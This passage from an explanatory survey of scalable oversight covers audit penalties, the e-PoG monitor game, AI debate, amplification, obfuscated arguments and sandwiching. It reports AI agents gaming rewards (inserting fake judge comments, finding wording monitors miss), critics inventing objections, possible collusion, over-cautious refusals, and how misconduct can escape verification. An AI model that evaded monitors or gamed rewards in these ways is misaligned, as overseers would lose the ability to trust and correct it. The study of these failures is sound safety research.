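### Penalties too rare to learn from

In the oracle model, a randomly guessed seed exposes the shortcut with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so the penalty would have to be about 10⁴⁸ times the gain to make the expected reward for cheating negative. Even after a trillion trillion audits, the chance that any of them had caught the agent would be less than 10⁻²⁴, so an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would never learn that the penalty exists. Saunders assumes instead that the agent correctly models the reward scheme, in which case the threat alone could deter it.

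Slow learning is a problem even when audits have a 1% chance of detecting each copied essay. If an agent copies 50 essays in one round of training, there is a 61% chance that the audits catch none of them, in which case the round reinforces copying. When an audit catches one, the penalty is enormous, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, shows that rewards of large magnitude make the estimated training gradient noisier.

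Suppose the penalty is 120, safely above the threshold. Copying then lowers the agent's reward by 0.21 per essay on average, but the reward for a single copied essay has a standard deviation of about 12. It takes roughly 13,000 copied essays to distinguish that average from zero with reasonable confidence. A much larger penalty would make the loss easier to detect, but it would also make the rare updates more disruptive.

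Some training methods also limit the size of a penalty. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent trained to play the video game Space Invaders. The training method turned every reward into +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh the rewards the agent might get in the rest of the game.

A developer who trains a language model with the method GRPO can't make up for rare detection just by raising the penalty. GRPO takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight attempts, the adjusted reward can therefore never fall below about −2.65, whether the original penalty was 99 or 99 million.

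Learning from penalties also requires the agent to misbehave. *Trial without Error* points out that an agent trained this way can't avoid catastrophes entirely, because it has to cause some to learn that they are bad. The agent may also forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, report that agents tend to return periodically to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid. They add a second model that predicts how likely a catastrophe is and penalises the agent as the danger rises, so the agent can be penalised before a rare catastrophe happens.

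### Cautious agents and careful cheats

A penalty large enough to deter faults that are hard to find is far too large for faults that are easy to find. Saunders imagines an agent choosing whether to write an essay on Shakespeare or on an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that the agent might accidentally repeat what one of them says.

Suppose the Shakespeare essay is worth 0.9 and the essay about the blog post is worth 0.5, but there is a 2% chance that the Shakespeare essay repeats a book the overseer already knows. The overseer would certainly notice, and the penalty is still 99. This risk lowers the agent's expected reward for the Shakespeare essay by about 2, so it writes about the blog post.

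False alarms have a similar effect. If audits wrongly flag honest work with probability f, honest work also carries an expected penalty, and the deterrence condition becomes

P > g(1 − p)/(p − f).

If audits catch cheating with probability p = 1% and wrongly flag honest outputs with probability f = 0.5%, the penalty has to exceed 198 to deter cheating, instead of 99 without false flags. At that penalty, honest outputs lose about 1 each on average. If audits flag honest work as often as cheating, no penalty deters cheating.

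An agent that suspects a fault in its work can reduce its expected penalty by making the fault less likely or by making it harder to find. Saunders acknowledges that the scheme rewards both. With a penalty of 100, for example, copying brings no average gain if audits catch it 1% of the time, but a form of copying that they catch only 0.1% of the time brings an average gain of about 0.9. Training can favour copying that is harder to detect even if the agent never plans to evade an audit, because copies that escape detection earn more reward.

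Similarly, Chris Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (*NYU Law Review*) argues that legal theories of enforcement largely ignore what offenders do to avoid getting caught, even though it is half the practical problem of law enforcement.

Saunders proposes setting a separate penalty for each fault. If the overseer knows the chance p of detecting a fault, it can set the penalty at K/p, where K is a fixed amount. The expected penalty is then K for every fault, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one that is harder to find. In the Shakespeare case, detection is certain, so the penalty is only K and a 2% risk carries an expected penalty of 0.02K.

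Saunders considers it unrealistic to expect the overseer to know p exactly. An underestimate still deters misconduct the agent knows about but leaves the agent somewhat too cautious. Overestimating p is more dangerous. If the overseer believes it catches 1% of copies but catches only 0.2%, the expected penalty is a fifth of what it intended. A developer can measure how often audits catch test copies, but the agent may have found a method of copying that nobody thought to test.

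### Auditors who stop looking

The chance of detection can also fall because the auditor has less reason to check. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this with a model based on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Training rewards an auditor for catching misconduct but charges it for each audit and for false alarms. If the agent always behaves, auditing is a waste, and if nobody audits, misbehaving pays. Under ordinary conditions, the only point at which neither has a reason to change is a mixture:

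- The agent behaves well with probability (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost).
- The auditor checks with probability T/D, where T is what tempts the agent to misbehave and D is the difference between its reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one.

Suppose T is 1, and the auditor gains 10 for a catch and loses 1 per audit, with no extra loss for false alarms. If the penalty D is 10, the auditor checks 10% of outputs and the agent behaves well 90% of the time. Raising D to 100 cuts auditing to 1%, but the agent still behaves well 90% of the time. Training may not settle at this balance, because the balance generally isn't stable.

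Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. A separate algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had been doing. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed.

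On a separate benchmark, the agent gave wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent trained with a simple fixed reward. But it also declined far more tasks and solved fewer overall, again showing excessive caution. Each method was trained only once, and the tasks were in programming, where running the code shows whether an answer is right.

### A game between an agent, a monitor and a verifier

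Li and colleagues propose a version that tries to raise the chance of detection instead of relying on huge penalties. They call it an Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Extensive-Form Game, or e-PoG. It works as follows:

1. The agent does a task, leaving a full record of its actions. A rater sees only part of the record, such as the final answer, and gives a reward R.
2. A monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
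3. A verifier, which training doesn't change, checks the monitor's claim against the record and gives it a score V.

| The monitor's claim | Score V |
|---|---|
| Correctly identifies a deception | +c |
| Correctly reports no deception | 0 |
| Makes a false or unsupported accusation, or misses a deception | −c |

The monitor's payoff is V, and the agent's is R − λV, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, Li and colleagues treat negative scores as zero when they calculate the agent's penalty, because otherwise the agent would gain whenever the monitor made a mistake.

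The solution is an equilibrium in which the monitor makes the highest-scoring claim about every possible record, and the agent takes the actions that earn it the most reward given that monitor. These records include those of deceptions the agent never commits, because deterrence depends on what would happen if it did. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the game is finite. One can find it by working backwards, first choosing the monitor's best claim for each record and then the agent's best behaviour.

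### How large the penalty has to be

An equilibrium isn't necessarily honest, since a weak penalty may leave deception profitable. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is honest if the verifier is perfect, one of the truly best policies is honest, and every deceptive policy meets this condition:

λ × (average verified score) > Δ(deceptive policy) − Δ(honest policy).

Δ is the evaluation error, as before. No policy is truly better than the honest one, so a deceptive policy can earn higher ratings only through evaluation error. The expected penalty must exceed that advantage so that the honest policy earns more reward overall.

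Suppose a policy deceives in half of its episodes and gains an advantage of 0.3 from evaluation error, averaged over all episodes. With c = 1, its average verified score is 0.5, so λ must exceed 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The earlier deterrence condition for an agent that keeps its gain gives the same threshold when the gain is 0.6 per deceptive episode and detection is certain. If an imperfectly trained monitor exposed only a quarter of the deceptions, λ would have to exceed 2.4.

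When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues consider any λ above 1 large enough, because deception can't increase the reward by more than 1 per episode. This too depends on a monitor that reliably catches the deception.

### How much verifier error the guarantee can tolerate

The guarantee can also hold with an imperfect verifier. Suppose the correct score for a right claim is always at least c higher than for a wrong one, and the verifier's average score for any claim differs from the correct score by at most ε. In the worst case, errors lower the right claim's score by ε and raise the wrong claim's by ε, which leaves a difference of c − 2ε. The right claim therefore still scores higher on average if ε is less than c/2.

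For an honest record with c = 1, a correct report of no deception should score 0 and a false accusation should score −1. If ε is 0.4, these scores can shift to −0.4 and −0.6, so the monitor still does better by telling the truth. If ε is 0.6, they can shift to −0.6 and −0.4, in which case the monitor learns to make false accusations.

Verifier error also raises the penalty needed. If ε is 0.4 in the example above and the policy otherwise behaves like the honest one, λ may have to exceed 3 instead of 0.6.

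To keep errors low, Li and colleagues require the monitor to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, then explain how these show deception. A simple program checks that the quotations appear in the record. The verifier, a language model, then judges whether they support the accusation.

An experiment tested how much these steps matter, using a question-answering task with a forbidden tool. Without the quotation check, the verifier approved about half of the bad claims, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The agent also used it almost every time when the verifier had to judge claims without written reasoning, because the verifier then rejected 87% of the valid ones. With all the steps in place, the estimated error was between 0.18c and 0.49c, depending on the verifier model, and the agent almost never used the tool.

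These estimates don't establish that the theorem applies, because they are based on average error rates, while the theorem requires the error rate to stay within the limit for every possible claim. A verifier with a low average error might still misjudge one kind of deception every time, and training would reward the agent for finding it.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained three agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

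- *Role-play.* The agent plays a professional whose private work log describes past misconduct, such as leaving back doors in a client's code. The client then asks what went wrong. A reward model scores the answer.
- *Search.* The agent answers questions using a search engine. It can also use a lookup tool that gives the correct answer but is off limits. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.
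- *Shopping.* The agent buys products that match a request and has access to two forbidden tools that make this easier. The reward depends on the product.

The table gives the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B. The last two columns count only successes without forbidden tools.

| Training method | Deception in role-play | Success in search | Success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0% |
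| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Task reward and general safety training | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor with verified claims | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| e-PoG | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| e-PoG with a weaker monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

Averaged over the three agents, e-PoG beat the best alternative by 26 percentage points on deception, 15.3 on search and 39.8 on shopping. Most of the shopping lead came from the two smaller agents. With Qwen3-8B, e-PoG led by only 5.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

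The results with fixed monitors show why the monitor needs continued training. With the verdict monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agent found wording that the monitor missed. Li and colleagues suggest that once a single deceptive answer escapes, training reinforces it until it dominates. Saunders predicted this incentive towards harder-to-find faults. e-PoG updates the monitor several times for each agent update, so the monitor can adapt to new evasions. Li and colleagues prove that this training converges under idealised assumptions, but note that achieving convergence in practice remains an open problem.

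They attribute deception to raters who see too little. Training on the task reward alone did push use of the forbidden search tool to nearly 100%, but in role-play the same kind of training made both Qwen agents less deceptive, which fits their explanation less well. The reward model in the role-play task received the full record, including the work log, so any deception it rewarded came from poor judgement rather than missing evidence.

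The weaker monitor had 3 billion parameters and supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent. It caught less at first and needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. This is encouraging for overseers less capable than the agent, although the verifier still had 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method works when both the monitor and the verifier are much weaker than the agent.

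### Misconduct that leaves no trace in the record

In all three tasks, the record contained the evidence of misconduct. The work log showed what the agent had done, and the tool instructions included which tools were off limits. The monitor had to notice and explain the evidence, but it never had to discover facts missing from the record.

An agent that copies a book it remembers from training may leave no evidence in the record, which would show only a request and an essay. A monitor that correctly suspected plagiarism would have nothing to quote, so the verifier would reject the accusation. The rule that protects honest agents from invented accusations would therefore protect this agent too. An agent that hid a message in a cat picture would avoid the penalty in the same way. A larger λ wouldn't help, because the penalty applies only to verified claims.

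Adding the agent's written reasoning to the record might reveal some of these cases. But penalising the agent for what its reasoning reveals may train it to reveal less (see "Asking the agent to show its work").

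## Using a second AI system to inform the overseer

In e-PoG, the monitor can only prove misconduct that shows in the record. A second AI system that knows what the agent knows could bring in evidence from outside the record. If a story was copied from a book and the second system names the book, the overseer only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than finding the source. This requires the second system to know the source and have an incentive to reveal it.

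### Debate about a copied story

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers can train both sides by having a model play against copies of itself.

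A debate about a copied story might go like this:

1. Alice, the agent, submits the story and claims that it is original and worth 9 out of 10.
2. Bob, the opponent, answers that it is worth 0 because Alice reworded a little-known novel, which he names.
3. Alice replies that both works retell the same folk tale.
4. Bob shows the judge a page of the novel beside a page of the story. A minor character takes the same odd detour in both, and the folk tale has no such character.
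5. Alice has no good answer. The judge, who has read two pages, decides for Bob.

Alice would have done better with an original story worth 5. Bob could still accuse her of copying, but he would have to name a book, and the judge would see that its pages don't match her story.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both sides do best by telling the truth, but Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. Both sides may give the same answer, so Bob can agree that a story is original and doesn't have to lie. If he says it was copied, he needs evidence that he couldn't have invented. The page of the novel, for example, has to come from a source the judge trusts, because otherwise Bob could write a matching page himself.

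In a debate, a judge can settle a large question by checking one small part of it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, a judge with modest computing power can decide much harder problems this way than by checking one agent's proof. But the theory assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong.

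Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, received only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a wrong digit at the start. A developer who runs debates should therefore make both sides commit to an answer first.

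### What the opponent has to know

If Bob is a copy of the agent, he learned from the same books, so he may recognise the source. But he doesn't automatically know what the agent did on this occasion. In the oracle model, he would know about the shortcut but not which seed the agent used, so he would have no advantage over the overseer. He also couldn't expose a hidden message in a cat picture without the third party's key. A developer can supply some of what Bob is missing by giving him the agent's logs, the files it read and, where possible, its internal state.

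Bob tells the truth because he expects it to help him win. This incentive works only while the judge can tell true accusations from false ones. If false accusations are just as convincing and easier to produce, training will teach Bob to make them.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification gives the overseer assistants instead of an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. It works in rounds:

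1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Many copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new model on the combined answers, or have the person and the copies rate its outputs together.
4. Copies of the new model become the assistants for the next round.

Suppose the agent wrote its story using a library of 10,000 books. The person can give each book to a different copy and ask whether the story follows it. This covers the whole library, whereas Saunders's auditor checks only a sample. But if the copies wrongly flag 1% of the books, the person will still have about 100 false leads to read.

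Each assistant needs only the story and one book, so none has to know which book the agent used. But the person has to know where to look. If the agent learned a book in training that isn't in the library, the assistants won't find it by splitting up the search, and assistants from an earlier round may never have seen it. The assistants learned to be honest in training supervised by an earlier team of a person and assistants, so a fault that team missed can carry over into later rounds.

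*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, which trains helpers specifically for evaluation. Developers first use human feedback to train helpers on tasks that people can judge, such as summarising a plot or finding a story's likely sources. People then use these helpers to judge an agent on a harder task, and that agent may help them judge the next one.

A helper that looks for sources is rewarded when people confirm a match, so its reward doesn't depend on how highly they rate the story. The scheme assumes that helping to evaluate an output is easier than producing it. Detecting plagiarism is easy if the helper has access to the agent's sources, but otherwise it may be harder than writing the story.

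### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. The researchers changed the rules to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and chose the meaning later, so the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But the researchers had no answer to a strategy they call an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither side knows where the mistake is.

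Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows the conclusion is false. He chooses which half of the argument to examine, then which half of that half, until ten choices have led to a single step. Bob always reaches the flaw if he knows where it is, but if he has to guess, he reaches it on average once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge sees a correct step and decides for Alice.

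The judge can't distrust every long argument, because an honest argument may also need 1,024 steps. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument has a flaw, checks 20 steps at random and finds nothing. The chance of a flaw is still 49.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, the judge would have to check 973 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

Constructing such an argument takes little skill. The debater picks many claims that support the false conclusion, each with about a 50% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, and the debater can make the argument without knowing which.

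Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test proves that it has factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the argument looks unlike an honest one. The physics arguments worry them more because they couldn't find a similar difference between the dishonest arguments and honest ones.

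In these cases, the helper knows the output is bad but can't pass on that knowledge in a form the overseer can check. Human experts are often in this position, because they know many things from experience rather than from an argument a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when a checkable argument exists, it may be far too long for the AI system to write out.

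The problem also limits amplification, which relies on splitting questions in the same way. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. If at least 100 of the 1,024 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, checking 44 steps at random would have about a 99% chance of exposing a false conclusion. The copied story doesn't raise this problem as long as Bob can name the book.

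### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with obfuscated arguments by changing what each side has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question a person can answer. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

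Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. He can still reject the conclusion, because he is sure that one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She now has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, so an argument whose false claim she can't locate doesn't help her.

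The guarantee assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly and that an honest Alice can find an argument in which she can answer every smaller question. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds to Alice as well as he can, and Alice can't do better given how he responds. Under these conditions, Alice answers correctly in all but a small share of cases. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the theorem limits how much more.

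Alice's argument must also be stable, meaning that for some number ρ, if each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

The argument with 1,024 steps shows how demanding this is. At each split, the conclusion needs both halves to be right, so ρ is 2. With ten levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ¹¹, or about 0.0005. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough that a dishonest Alice can't gain that much from his errors. The bound on his computing power grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, and by a factor of eight for each additional claim per round. The method therefore suits conclusions that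 rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains in which every step matters.

The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false claims through. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much human judging a debate needs.

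### Judges who can't see the text

Several experiments create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

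| Help the judge received | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges that could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they did the same for lone advisers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that with training, debaters used more evidence from the text and lone advisers used less, which may explain the difference.

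The setting favoured debate in two ways. A tool confirmed that each quotation came from the story. Without this check, the dishonest debater could have made up a different plot. Both debaters were also given the whole story, so the opponent was as well informed as the agent.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. When the judge couldn't see the text, debate again helped all but the weakest judge. Judges did even better when they could read the text, so giving it to the overseer is the better first step when a developer can do so. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden and the judge was only less capable than the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

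Kenton and colleagues also looked at advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, as a real agent would. Judges found lone advisers equally convincing whether the advisers were right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but trusted right ones somewhat less.

### When the judge lacks skill rather than information

More recent work helps explain why debate sometimes fails to help a less capable judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or grid puzzles and defended its solution. A critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the task and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct.

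The gain in the table is the change in the judge's score when a critic is added. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself, without and with a critic.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7 to 14, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
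| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had heard. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so this advantage alone doesn't make a model a useful critic.

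Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that does the most harm in training. Later rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's first statement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and every task had an answer that a program could check.

The results for people are encouraging but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited participants so that about half started with a false belief about a little-known technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser made no real difference to accuracy. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above guessing, so a developer who used these verdicts as rewards would often reward the wrong side.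 A weighted vote among several people was 65.3% accurate.

In the same study, debate raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit the way people judge arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories and then changed one side's style, for instance by adding jargon or logical fallacies. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not it was right. The study used only alterations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, although a debater trained to win would also look for alterations that work.

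### Training an agent against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic improves the agent itself. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems as "Alice" and criticise the solutions as "Bob". A weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

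Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into her solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With a critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

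In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited his critiques to 150 words. They had told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to object to them anyway because only objections were rewarded. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations, and letting Alice reply undid part of the harm. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the developer restricts it, though a word limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

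They cite a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They also found it hard to train an honest critic directly. Bob improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the true verdict, although separate training showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

### When to use a copy of the agent as the critic

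A copy of the agent can know enough to act as the critic if it remembers the decisive fact from training or the developer can give it material that contains the fact. The overseer must also be able to check the fact once the critic points it out. Both conditions hold for a security hole in a program and for a claim that contradicts a file the agent read. They hold for text copied from a book only if the critic can name the book, and having learned from the book in training doesn't ensure that. If the decisive fact is a random choice the agent made while working, the critic needs the log of that work.

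Another problem is that a critic copied from the agent may misunderstand the task in the same way the agent did. Suppose 20% of the agent's outputs contain a serious error. A critic that misses 30% of these errors would leave 6% of outputs with an unflagged error. A copy that misses 90% would leave 18%, and the overseer may trust those outputs more because two systems agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models a judge who almost always accepts an answer when both advisers give it. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented faults.

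A critic built on another developer's model is less likely to share the agent's misunderstandings but may also lack its knowledge. If the stakes justify the cost, the agent's developer can use this critic alongside one built on its own model and look closely at outputs on which the two disagree.

Collusion means that the critic recognises the problem but does not report it. Opposed rewards discourage this, because each system loses whatever the other gains. Irving and colleagues argue that this remains true over many debates, since any long-term arrangement that benefits one system must harm the other. The protection disappears if the developer rewards both systems for outputs that the overseer approves. It may also fail if the systems share an aim that outweighs reward.

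Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version by instructing both sides to mislead the judge. During training, Alice soon learned to ignore this instruction because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win, but Bob kept inventing errors. Kenton and colleagues left tests of models that had *learned* to be misaligned for future work, so the result provides little evidence about two copies that want to deceive the overseer.

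Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring two things before relying on a critic: whether it classifies outputs better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If both results are good, a single critique may be enough for rating finished outputs. Training an agent may require more, because the agent can learn what a fixed critic misses. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics that weren't trained alongside the agent worked no better than having no critic.

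## Testing whether the overseer knows enough

An overseer can't find its own blind spots by reviewing its past ratings. If it didn't notice that the agent copied an essay, its records show a highly rated essay, just as they would if the essay were original. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out more generally that people by definition struggle to judge the tasks for which they need help with oversight, so they also struggle to tell whether the help worked. Even apparent misconduct is hard to interpret, because an overseer who thinks the agent is misbehaving may be mistaken.

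A test therefore needs someone else who knows the truth and keeps it from the overseer until the overseer has finished rating. In the debates about hidden stories, for example, the researchers had the full text and the right answers. Experts can also supply the truth, or researchers can plant a fault themselves.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It uses a model that is better at some task than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably without help from the experts, who then grade the result.

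For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice out of a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. The model has learned from a lot of medical research, but also from outdated findings and bad advice on the internet. Once the group is satisfied with the advice, doctors check it. They serve only to expose mistakes while researchers develop the method. Researchers eventually want a method that works the first time, on tasks where no human expert could check the result.

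Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave participants a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. The others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants could not finish reading in the five minutes allowed. Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

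| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit for stories) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant closed 55% of the gap between individual participants and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the story questions. Participants did well by checking what it told them. They asked it for a quotation from the story and looked it up, or asked about each possible answer separately, resetting the conversation in between.

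Their overconfidence is more worrying. With the assistant, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. If a developer used such verdicts as rewards, nearly one in five of the rewards based on the most confident verdicts would be wrong, and the overseer would see no reason to recheck them.

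The test was also easier than real oversight. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. Bowman and colleagues left out two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help and beaten the model. The design requires people who know less than the model, but leaving out the others makes it harder to see when the assistant fails to help. Most importantly, nobody trained the assistant on the participants' verdicts, so it could not learn which errors they would miss.

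In the discussion of Cotra's proposal, a reader objected that people can't reliably evaluate outcomes, so a project that relies on their judgement may produce a system that only looks good. Expert graders only partly solve this, because even a literary scholar may not have the source of a disguised copy. To measure an information gap, graders need the agent's logs, files and sources as well as expertise. Gupta and Pruthi came close to this when they asked the researchers whose work the AI systems had apparently copied.

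### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching measures how good an overseer's judgements are. An agent trained on those judgements may turn out better or worse than they are. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI designed a way to study this in 2023, using a small model in place of the human overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
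2. Train a larger model, the student, on labels that the weak supervisor produces.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which shows what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 20/30, or two thirds. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

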